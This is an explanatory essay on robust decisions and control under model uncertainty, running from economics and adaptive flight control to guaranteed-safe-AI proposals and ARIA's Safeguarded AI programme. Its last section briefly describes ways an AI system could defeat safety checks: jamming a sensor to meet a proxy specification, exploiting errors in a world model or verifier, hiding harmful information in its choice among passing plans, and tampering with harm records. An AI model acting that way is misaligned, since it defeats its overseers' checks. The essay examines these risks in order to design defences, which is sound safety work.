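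Levin and Williams then tried the average-loss rules in five other models. When output counted toward the loss, it was 3% to 68% above the minimum, which they call reasonable but "not stellar". These tests are better evidence than success in the three models used to design the rules. But the five models are not a random sample, and four of them came from the earlier studies, so the result doesn't give a limit on how often a rule would fail.

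### Every distribution near one model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought ideas from robust control into economics. They start with one model, which gives a probability distribution p over outcomes, and guard against every distribution q that is close to it. They measure closeness by *relative entropy*,

D(q‖p) = ∑ q(x)·ln(q(x)/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. This is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart with data.

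Suppose the model gives a crisis a probability of 1%, and the bank considers every distribution with a relative entropy of at most 0.05. The worst one raises the probability of a crisis and keeps all the other outcomes in proportion, so q, the new probability, must satisfy

q·ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.99) ≤ 0.05.

The highest solution is about 5.5%. The same radius raises a probability of 0.1% to about 2.3%, and one of 50% to about 66%. Rare events can therefore become many times more likely, but an event with zero probability in the original model still has zero probability throughout the neighbourhood.

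A radius of 0.05 also determines how much data it would take to notice the error. If the true distribution is at that distance and observations are independent, each one adds 0.05 on average to the natural log of the likelihood ratio favoring the true distribution over the model. After 60 observations, which would take the bank 15 years at one per quarter, the ratio would be about 20 to 1.

Hansen and Sargent often replace the fixed radius with a penalty. The worst case is then the highest value of

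E_q[loss] − θ·D(q‖p),

which equals θ·ln E_p[exp(loss/θ)]. A smaller θ means more concern about errors in the model. If a crisis costs 1 and θ = 0.57, the result for the 1% crisis is about 2.7%. This is not an upper limit on the probability of a crisis. It means that, for any distribution q, the probability is at most about 2.7% + 0.57·D(q‖p). At a distance of 0.05 this gives 5.5% again, and at 0.1 it gives 8.4%. The guarantee weakens with distance but has no sharp edge.

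Levin and Williams object that the true economy may be far from the chosen model. Sargent had anticipated part of this criticism, noting that altered shocks still pass through the original model's equations. Levin and Williams point to a study by Marc Giannoni that allowed for uncertain parameters in the forward-looking model. The resulting rules relied even more on the previous interest rate, a reliance that makes the backward-looking model unstable. Guarding against small errors in the model made the policy more vulnerable to a large one. This is strong evidence against relying on a neighbourhood of one model, but Levin and Williams didn't test Hansen and Sargent's own rules in the three models.

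The rival-model approach has the opposite weakness, because Levin and Williams assume that each model's parameters are exactly right. A rule could therefore pass in all three models and still fail after a small change to one of them. Sargent's concern about similar models also remains, since even three quite different models may share a false assumption. In 2003, Levin and colleagues described the two approaches as complementary.

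### Neighbourhoods around several models

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci combine them. They start with a set of *structured* models, each based on a substantive theory of how the economy works, and add a penalized neighbourhood around each. With relative entropy as the distance, the value of a policy is

max over structured models m of θ·ln E_m[exp(loss/θ)].

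With only one structured model, this is Hansen and Sargent's criterion. As θ grows, concern about errors within each model disappears, leaving Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule for the structured models.

Suppose a risky policy causes a loss of 100 with probability 1% in one model and 0.8% in another, and no loss otherwise. A cautious policy has a certain loss of 1.2. Checking only the two models favours the risky policy, because its expected loss is at most 1. With θ = 57, the earlier penalty on a scale where a crisis is a loss of 100, the risky policy's values become 2.7 and 2.1. The cautious policy's value stays at 1.2, because changing the probabilities can't affect a certain loss, so the combined criterion favours the cautious policy.

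Using several small neighbourhoods also avoids the need for an enormous one around a single model. If a crisis has a probability of 1% in one theory and 30% in another, the second is at a distance of at least 0.78 from the first. A neighbourhood that wide would also include distributions in which an event is certain even though the first theory gives it a 50% probability, so it would rule out very little about anything else. Two small neighbourhoods can cover both theories without this loss of information.

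The criterion doesn't determine which theories to include or how large θ should be. Because it uses the worst model, a model with high losses under every policy can still dominate the choice, as the mixed model did for Levin and Williams. Relative entropy measures only how hard distributions are to tell apart, so a neighbourhood may include distributions that contradict well-established facts. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) deals with this for statistical estimates by keeping the entropy penalty but considering only distributions that satisfy constraints based on what the researcher knows about the possible errors.

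The neighbourhoods may still be needed even with more data. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) explains that if every candidate model is wrong, Bayesian weights eventually concentrate on the one nearest to the truth in relative entropy. That model's weight can approach 100% even if it badly understates the probability of a rare crisis. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) therefore separates a person's uncertainty about which model is right, their attitude to that uncertainty, and their fear that all the models are wrong. Learning can reduce the uncertainty about which model is right without reducing the allowance for all of them being wrong. That allowance protects against underestimating the risk in the long run, but only if it is large enough to reach from the nearest model to the truth.

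Allowances of this kind do not cover an event that has zero probability in every structured model. For example, if none of the models includes a certain kind of bank, a run on such banks has zero probability in all of them. Any distribution that gives the run a positive probability is infinitely far from every structured model, so it never affects the choice of policy, however small θ is.

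## Whether the real system lies in the class, and what a wider class costs

By the end of the 1970s, control engineers had proved that several kinds of *adaptive controller*, which change their own settings as they run, would stabilize every system in a very large class. The coefficients of the system's equations could be unknown, but the proofs required an upper limit on its *order*, the number of internal variables in its equations, and exact knowledge of its *relative degree*, which determines how steeply its response falls off at high frequencies. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected that no real system satisfies these assumptions, because small delays and fast vibrations mean that its order has no limit. A controller with a valid stability proof could therefore become unstable on a system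 that looked almost the same as one in the class.

### Rohrs's counterexample

The example starts with a system whose transfer function from command to output is 2/(s + 1), where s = jω for a sine wave of frequency ω. If the controller sets the command to −k times the output, the closed loop's characteristic polynomial is s + 1 + 2k. Its only root is −(1 + 2k), so the loop is stable for every positive gain k.

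The system in the simulations also had a fast part, which multiplies the response by 229/(s² + 30s + 229). For slow signals this factor is close to 1. At one radian per second, it changes the size of the response by 0.4% and delays it by about 2% of a cycle. But the polynomial is now

(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458k = s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k.

The loop is stable, by the earlier rule for cubics, as long as 31 × 259 = 8,029 exceeds 229 + 458k, so k must be below about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates indefinitely at 16.1 radians per second.

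A fixed gain of 1 would be perfectly safe. The adaptive controller, however, has two settings that it keeps changing. It sends the command k_r·r − k·y, where r is the target and y the measured output, and it tries to make y follow the output y_m of a reference model, 3/(s + 3). The rules are

dk/dt = y·(y − y_m) and dk_r/dt = r·(y_m − y).

The simulations started at k = 0.65, far below the limit. When the target contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the loop became unstable within 20 seconds. The loop did not become unstable with a slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second, so an engineer who tested only the slower wave would have missed the instability.

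Disturbances caused a slower failure. In one simulation the target was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 affected the measured output. The reference model's output is then zero too, so k grows at the rate y² and can never come down. While the loop is stable, y settles at about 3/(1 + 2k), which gives

dk/dt = 9/(1 + 2k)².

By this approximation, k reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. Over that time the measured error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.09, so the controller appears to be improving until it fails. If the system really were 2/(s + 1), the same drift would be harmless, because every positive gain would be stable.

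### The objections and the repairs

The 1982 paper concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms "with confidence". Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) corrected errors in the earlier simulations but still denied that the algorithms were serious practical alternatives to other methods. The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), is milder. It accepts adaptive control where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

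In *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper*, Åström (1985) offered a different explanation, that the controller was adjusting two settings using data that could determine only one. With a constant target, the output settles where y = 2(k_r·r − k·y), so it equals the target whenever k_r = k + ½. The intended settings, k = 1 and k_r = 1.5, satisfy this equation. So do k = 18 and k_r = 18.5, which make the real loop unstable. The data fit both solutions equally well, and small disturbances can push the settings along this line of solutions. A target that includes a large enough, slow enough sine wave determines both settings and stops the drift. Where engineers can't choose the target, Åström suggested adding test signals or switching off the adaptation when the data are poor. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) examines the problem in more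 detail.

In the journal version, Rohrs and colleagues had already warned that varied inputs alone do not solve the problem. The wave at 16.1 radians per second counted as varied enough by the usual measure, yet it destabilized the loop. Even with suitable inputs, the controller may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. Åström's position was similar, since he also required slow waves. On either account, stability depends on the inputs as well as on the controller and the system. Rohrs, Stein and Åström wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985) together.

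Later repairs mostly limit how far the settings can move. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* describes several of them. It also notes that an unstable adaptive controller contributed to the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s. Nguyen's own method adds a term of strength ν that pulls the settings back towards zero. If the adaptation is very fast, the controller acts like one with a fixed feedback gain of 2/ν. Rohrs's system is stable when ν is above 0.117, which again limits the gain to about 17. With the added term, the output no longer follows the reference model exactly.

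However, Nguyen used the equation for the fast part to calculate 0.117. This repairs the example by adding the missing dynamics to the model, so an engineer who didn't know about them couldn't do the same calculation. Other methods need different information. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues keep the settings within a boundary, for linear systems whose internal variables can all be measured. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* stabilizes the system with another adaptive method.

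### Testing whether a system belongs to a class

Engineers can test a class against data before they rely on a proof about it. In *model invalidation*, they record a system's inputs and outputs and check whether any member of the class, with any permitted measurement error, could have produced that record. If none could, the system is not in the class.

Suppose engineers want to know whether Rohrs's system belongs to the class of stable first-order systems with positive gain. They feed it a sine wave at one radian per second and measure the size and delay of the response. The first-order system 1.775/(s + 0.767) would give the same response, so this test can't show that Rohrs's system is outside the class. At four radians per second, the output lags the input by 105°. No member of the class lags by more than 90°, so this measurement alone shows that the system is outside the class, provided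 the measurement error is smaller than 15°. The engineers will find this out only if they test at a high enough frequency.

The same question applies to a class built around a nominal model, with an unknown block Δ whose size is at most 1. A computer calculates the smallest Δ that reproduces the data. If that Δ has size 1.3, the error bounds are too tight.

*Conformance testing* does much the same for a finished product. Engineers give the product chosen inputs and check whether the model allows each output. If an output isn't allowed, they can repair the product or widen the class. But if they widen the class until it covers every past test, those tests are no longer evidence that it covers the product, and they need new ones. If they then draw 59 new units at random from the production line and all conform, the sampling formula from flight control clearance gives 95% confidence that at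 most 5% of the line's output fails to conform. This helps limit α, the chance that the real system lies outside the class, but only for departures that the tests could have revealed.

Data can refute membership in a class but never prove it, because membership depends on how the system behaves for every possible input and at every future moment. For example, a valve that has worked in every test might always work, or it might stick once the water reaches a height it has never reached before. Both hypotheses predict the test results equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and more tests at the old heights can't change their relative odds. Evidence about the new height has to come from somewhere else, such as the valve's design or trials of similar valves in deeper tanks.

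*Run-time monitoring* continues to compare the model's predictions with the system's behavior while the system is in use, and switches to a backup when the predictions fail. It can catch conditions that nobody tested, but only after they have had a visible effect. The backup must also be able to recover from whatever state the system has reached. The claim that it can do so is about a second class of models, which must include the real system even though that system has just been found to lie outside the first class.

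Choosing what to monitor can also require knowledge of the missing dynamics. In the simulation with the constant disturbance, an alarm for large errors would not have gone off as the error shrank. An alarm at k = 10 would have gone off in time, but an engineer needs to know at least roughly where the limit of 17 lies to choose that threshold.

### What Bode's integral allows

Widening the class makes it easier to believe that the class contains the real system, but fewer controllers then work for every member, and eventually none do. A result by the American engineer Hendrik Bode shows where that happens for linear feedback loops.

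Let L be the loop response, the product of the system and its controller. The *sensitivity*, S = 1/(1 + L), is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the output. Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1. By the small-gain theorem, the loop also stays stable under any stable error in L that is smaller than 1/|S| at every frequency. It can therefore tolerate every stable error smaller than 1/M, where M is the highest value of |S| at any frequency.

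For loops with a relative degree of at least two, Bode's *sensitivity integral* is

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π·∑ Re(pᵢ),

where the integral runs over all positive frequencies and the pᵢ are the unstable roots of L. If L has no unstable roots, the total is zero, so any reduction in sensitivity at some frequencies means an increase at others. If it has some, the total is positive and amplification has to outweigh reduction. Gunter Stein, one of the authors of the Rohrs papers, made this the subject of the first Bode Lecture, *Respect the Unstable* (1989), and compared the quantity under the integral to dirt.

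In theory, a designer could spread the dirt so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it did no harm. Real hardware works as intended only up to some *available bandwidth* Ω, above which |S| stays near 1. With a single unstable root p, the average of ln|S| below Ω is then πp/Ω, so

M ≥ exp(πp/Ω).

For p = 6 and Ω = 40 radians per second, M is at least 1.60, so the loop can tolerate errors only up to size 0.62. If the class includes every stable error up to size 0.65, no linear controller can stabilize every model in the class.

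### The X-29 and the X-59

Those numbers come from the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Without its controller, a small pitching error would have doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Military rules asked for a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two. Stein assumed a simple shape for |S|. It rises in proportion to frequency until Ω₁, where good performance ends, stays flat at M until Ω, and is 1 after that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

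M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ω].

With Ω₁ = 3, M is 1.73. A peak that high guarantees a phase margin of only 34°, and guaranteeing 45° requires a peak of 1.31 or less. With the same p and Ω₁, that would have taken an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what the aircraft had. Stein recalled that the design teams "argued for years" over what each was doing wrong. This calculation would have shown at the start that the aircraft was marginal. The X-29 eventually flew with an exemption from the usual margins.

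In 2025, NASA published a re-examination of this calculation by Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, who used detailed linear models of the X-29. The table shows the results for its main digital controller, with predictions from Stein's formula for Ω₁ = 3 and Ω = 40:

| Speed (Mach) | Unstable root p | M from Stein's formula | M in the detailed model | Phase margin |
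|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.51 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 49° |
| 0.70 | 2.86 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45° |
| 0.90 | 5.12 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 35° |

The trend supports Stein, and at Mach 0.9 the phase margin was well short of 45°. But the formula overstated the aircraft's robustness. The middle row also shows that the phase margin can be good even when M is high. The guarantee from M covers gain and phase errors that occur together, so the margin for phase alone can be larger.

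Grauer also confirmed Stein's bandwidth of 40 radians per second but found different causes for it. Stein attributed the limit to vibrations of the airframe and the speed of the flight computer, but the vibrations began at about 70 radians per second and the computer was fast enough. The limit came mainly from the actuators, at about 20 radians per second, and from the controller, which partly compensated for their lag. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the controller as well as the hardware. Before anyone had designed a controller, an engineer would probably have used the actuators' limit of 20, which gives M = 3.0 for the X-29 and makes the problem look much worse than it was.

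The same difficulty arose with NASA's X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed for a quieter boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, with p up to 3.1, but its airframe starts to vibrate at about half the X-29's frequency, so its controller has less bandwidth. Stein's formula was too optimistic for the 203 flight conditions that Grauer examined when it used a bandwidth of 25 radians per second, a guess based on the hardware. Two ways of fitting the bandwidth to the sensitivity curve at a single flight condition gave 16 and 31 radians per second. The gain and phase margins calculated directly from the models were acceptable, although NASA had already lowered its requirements to suit the aircraft and its mission.

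Bode's integral is exact, and Grauer's numerical checks agreed with it to every digit shown. The integral proves that a limit exists, but finding that limit for a particular aircraft requires an accurate model. NASA narrowed the class for both aircraft by lowering the required margins. The controller no longer has to tolerate some errors that the original rules included, so someone has to judge that those errors won't occur.

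### When the worst-case design carries more risk

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that engineers often narrow the class of models without accounting for the risk. One of their examples is a tank that drains through a hole. When engineers linearize its equation around a water level H, one coefficient is proportional to 1/√H and grows without limit as the tank empties. A design that assumes a bounded range for this coefficient therefore leaves out some water levels. They also prove that for every linear controller in a broad family, some values of the system's coefficients make the loop unstable. A worst-case design has to exclude those values, while a probabilistic design can include them and accept a small chance of failure.

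Their main example is the system q/(s − p), where p and q are independent and normally distributed, p with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and q with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The worst-case designer considers only values within 17 of each mean, a class with a 91% chance of containing the real system. Controller A, 30/(s + 10), provably stabilizes every system in this class, while controller B, a constant gain of 2, fails in one small corner of it. But A fails whenever p is above 10, which is outside the class and has a probability of about 2.3%. B fails only if p exceeds 2q, which has a probability of about 0.02%, so A fails 112 times as often as B overall.

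The two-part bound on the total risk, β + α, doesn't show this difference. Both controllers have an α of 9%, and β is zero for A and less than one in a million for B, so the bound is 9% for both. It assumes that a controller always fails outside the class, whereas A fails there about a quarter of the time and B about 0.2% of the time. The bound is correct, but it can't be used to rank two controllers that differ mainly in what they do outside the class.

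The example is weaker as an argument against worst-case design in general. A constant gain of 3 makes the system unstable only if p exceeds 3q. It passes the worst-case test, since p is at most 7 in the class and 3q is at least 9, and its probability of failure is only about 0.005%, lower than that of either other controller. Controller A is the same gain with a lag added, and the lag causes nearly all of its failures. Chen and colleagues reasonably expect a worst-case design to do badly outside its class, because it was not designed to do well there. But engineers can require a proof over the class and then use random draws from a wider range to choose among the controllers that pass.

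The probabilities also depend on the form of the model. If Rohrs's fast part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), multiplies this system's response, the average system is still stable with a gain of 2 or 3 but is unstable with Controller A. The gain of 2 now fails in about 22% of cases instead of 0.02%, and the gain of 3 in about 35%, so the gain of 3 is now more likely to fail than the gain of 2. The normal distributions give some probability to every range of values for p and q, but none to a system with a fast part.

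## Proposals for AI systems with safety guarantees

Aircraft engineers who want to prove something about a controller can start from well-tested equations. Some AI researchers hope to prove similar things about AI systems that write software, run infrastructure or plan research, but nobody has equations for many of these systems' effects. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach *guaranteed safe AI*. The AI system proposes an action or plan, which takes effect only after a separate program has established a limit on the harm it could do. The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the program checks only its proposals.

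### World model, specification and verifier

The framework combines a world model with a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which checks the AI system's output against the specification. Formally, a world model m takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next:

m(s, a) = {P₁, P₂, …}.

The set of distributions may be infinite, as with a credal set. If it always contains just one distribution, the verifier is checking a single model. If it contains more, proving a limit on harm for all of them proves a property over a class of models, as in a robust Markov decision process.

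Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The lower levels are tests and automated searches for failures. They consider only the top three levels strong enough, and even the lowest of these requires a measure of how much remains unchecked when the verifier stops. The top level is a proof short enough for people to read.

Specifications also fall on a scale, which ends with one that encodes everything humans might want. Most practical specifications use a substitute that is easier to measure, but a capable AI system may satisfy the substitute without achieving what people wanted. For example, it could satisfy "the sensor never shows a water level above two metres" by jamming the sensor.

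### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

| Level | World model | What a guarantee would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | No stated class |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | That simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it finds scientists' own models credible | The models it generates |
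| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have fully audited | The audited models |
| 4 | Simplified models, each with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | Everything those laws allow |
| 5 | None, because the proof holds in all possible worlds | Every world |

A *causal model* describes what tends to happen together and what would change if someone intervened. At levels 2 and 3 there may be a distribution over such models, and a guarantee can then limit either the average risk across the models or the highest risk under any of them.

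At level 4, a *sound abstraction* leaves out detail without leaving out any possible behaviour. Suppose a simplified model of a tank records only whether the water is low, normal or high. If the physics allows even one normal level to become high within a minute, the simplified model must allow a move from normal to high. If the physics is right, the real tank can then never reach a state that the simplified model can't reach. But physical laws don't determine everything that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule's toxicity, which also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data.

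Level 5 covers the widest class, but few useful properties hold in every possible world. A proof at this level can show that a tank's controller never sends a command above some maximum, because that concerns only the controller's output, but it can't show that the controller never lets the tank overflow, because in some possible worlds a storm fills the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect a single system to mix levels, with strict models of its hardware and looser ones of society.

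### Covering whatever people do

The looser models would list people's possible behaviours without probabilities, an approach called *nondeterminism*, so a proof has to cover every combination of behaviours.

Suppose an AI system manages the water supply of 100 households, and each household's pipe can carry at most 10 litres a minute. Total demand can never exceed 1,000 litres a minute, even though nobody can predict when people will shower. If the pumps can deliver that much, supply will keep up with demand whatever the households do. The proof doesn't require a model of how people behave, and an engineer can check its main assumption by measuring the pipes.

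If the pumps deliver only 400 litres a minute, the proof fails, because the class includes the case where everyone turns on their taps at once. Certifying these pumps requires a claim about how people behave. If each household independently uses its full flow 20% of the time, demand averages 200 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 40, so it would almost never exceed 400. But households may not act independently at half-time in a popular football match, when many people may turn on their taps together.

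*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework's co-authors, accepts a limit of this kind. It recommends the approach for problems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for those that depend on individual people's actions in ways that don't average out. It also calls chatbots a poor fit, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

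### When the model may fail at any step

If a world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the estimated chance that it is right at all n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls quickly as plans get longer. Over 1,000 steps, the estimate is 99% if ε = 0.00001 but only 37% if ε = 0.001. An AI system that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in 17 minutes. To keep the estimate at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 years of error-free steps.

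The steps don't have to be independent, but ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is still 99% in the first case but zero in the second. On the other hand, the estimate treats every error in the model as a violation, even though many would be harmless.

More seriously, ε depends on what the AI system does. A system that searches many plans for one that passes may find a plan that passes only because the model is wrong about it, much as language models find answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only one. If 1,024 plans would pass, the AI system's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, which might include something harmful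 that the model doesn't represent. If only one plan can pass, the system can only propose it or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit. The plan could still be harmful if the model is wrong, but the AI system would not have selected it for that reason.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying the system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes again. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but the risk still accumulates. A hundred periods, each with a 99% guarantee, give only a 37% guarantee overall unless people use what they learn to improve the model. A monitor also helps if it can detect errors early enough for a backup controller to take over.

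### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

A learned world model usually leaves several hypotheses open. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare them to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can miss a danger if that member is in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is always at least as high as the correct member's prediction.

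Relying on the worst prediction from any conceivable theory would block every action, so Bengio and colleagues also consider how plausible each theory is. Let w(τ) be the weight of theory τ after updating on the data with Bayes' rule, and let h(τ) be the probability of harm it predicts for a proposed action. Their first rule picks the theory τ′ with the highest w(τ)·h(τ) and uses h(τ′) as the upper bound on the probability of harm.

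If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory τ* eventually has the highest weight. From then on,

w(τ′)·h(τ′) ≥ w(τ*)·h(τ*) and w(τ*) ≥ w(τ′), so h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*).

The limit is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the theorem guarantees this only after some finite amount of data, and it does not specify how much.

The second rule works even when the data aren't independent, such as the results of an AI system's own changing behaviour, because the true theory rarely loses much weight. The inverse of that weight, 1/w(τ*), never rises on average as data come in, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 0.05%.

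The rule ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among those theories as an upper limit on the true probability of harm. If α is below δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule always keeps the true theory and the limit always holds.

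Suppose three theories remain. Theory A has a weight of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, B has 9.9% and predicts 0.5%, and C has 0.1% and predicts 40%. The permitted risk is 1%. The true theory started with a weight of at least 1% and δ is 5%, so α must be below 0.05%.

| Method | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two of three theories below 1% | Accept |
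| Weighted average | 0.18% | Accept |
| First rule | 0.1% | Accept |
| Second rule, α = 0.04% | 40% | Reject |

If C is true, only the second rule prevents the action. The first rule allows it because there isn't yet enough data for C to have the highest weight. If A is true, the second rule blocks an action well within the limit. Raising α to 1% would remove C and allow the action, but the 95% guarantee would no longer apply.

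Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories, one of which was true. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. With α near zero, the second rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it kept little besides the most likely theory, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simulation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show that the cautious rule is better in practice.

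It also shows how small risks add up. A guardrail that used the true theory still let many runs end in explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

### What the guarantee needs from the prior

Bengio and colleagues' guarantees assume that the true theory has some initial weight. In the simulation it had 1/1,024, but for the real world the weight might be extremely small. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The second rule would then keep almost every theory that the data hadn't virtually ruled out, including some that predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

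If none of the theories is true, the guarantee no longer applies, and the weights can settle on a theory that badly understates a rare harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for limits that need only partial explanations of the world, which infra-Bayesian hypotheses also provide.

Following the most cautious of a few learned models has a clear advantage over taking a vote when at least one of them is right about the danger, because the others can't outvote it. But neural networks with similar training may all make the same error, including the most cautious one. Adding models helps only if the new ones include theories that the old ones left out.

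The rule can help with one kind of ambiguity that more data doesn't remove. One theory might predict harm while another predicts whether someone records harm, and both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. With a small enough α, the rule is very likely to keep both theories, so if the first counts tampering with the records as harmful, an AI system can avoid tampering even the first time it has the chance. A majority vote or an average across theories could allow the tampering.

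In practice, neural networks would have to approximate the weights and search for the cautious theory. These networks make errors, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure that the AI system hasn't learned to exploit those errors.

### Whether caution can make up for poor prediction

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework has only moved the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out specific threats directly. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also doubts that proofs will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of Dickson's examples, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its guarantee covered only whether the software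 would run as designed, not whether the spacecraft would land safely.

Proponents reply that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. The model also doesn't need complete information about the starting conditions if it allows for every one that might hold.

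Other critics accept this but argue that caution adds little, because predicting well is the hard part. Suppose an AI system has written 1,000 programs, and one contains a hidden, exploitable flaw. If the world model can't detect such flaws, it assigns every program the same range of possible risk, so a cautious limit rejects all 1,000 and a looser one accepts them all, including the flawed one. A model that could detect the flaws might need to contain nearly as much knowledge of software as the AI system, and might then be too complicated to prove anything about.

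Defenders answer that the model has to predict only what the specification mentions, and only for outputs that the AI system can produce. Cryptographers, for example, can prove that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions without modelling the people who use it. For software the answer is even better, because the verifier doesn't have to recognize every safe program. It can require the AI system to supply a proof of safety with each program and reject any program without one. The verifier would then reject many safe programs, but the AI system could keep trying until it found one that it could prove safe.

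Proving a property over a whole class is harder when the property concerns the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a test for whether a virus can infect people. Researchers would model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than simulate a whole body. A virus would pass if no pair of proteins could let it into a cell. The reply accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test would be safe only if every way into a cell depended on one such pair, because a virus whose proteins had to act together to get in could pass and still infect people.

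The critics therefore seem right that caution can't replace knowledge of how harm happens. But caution can make incomplete knowledge usable, as with the water pipes, when people know a limit that rules out harm and still leaves the AI system enough useful things to do.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

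By late November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA instead expanded its work on an open-source toolkit for building and checking formal models. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the toolkit was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet.

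Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million to the toolkit. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, which is a sensible place to start given the critics' objection, because people can describe what a program should do much more completely than they can describe a city or a body. An earlier American defence research programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by test teams, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

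The programme still aims to cover physical systems, using one mathematical language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Both are useful for the water supply, where engineers may have good records of how often the pumps fail but no reliable probabilities for how people will behave. They would have to invent probabilities for the households if the language could express nothing else. If it could express only sets of possible outcomes, the proof would have to treat a pump that fails one day in a thousand as one that might fail on any day, and assume that the pumps could all fail together.

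The language also has to let people combine models of different parts of a system, since a model of a whole power grid may be too large to verify at once. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on doing this for Lyapunov functions, the energy-like functions that engineers use to prove stability. The paper uses *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which the proof for each part assumes things about the other parts, and those assumptions must also be proved. But Ammann's thesis presents verified models of complex physical systems mostly as a goal, and the new language was still under development in May 2026.

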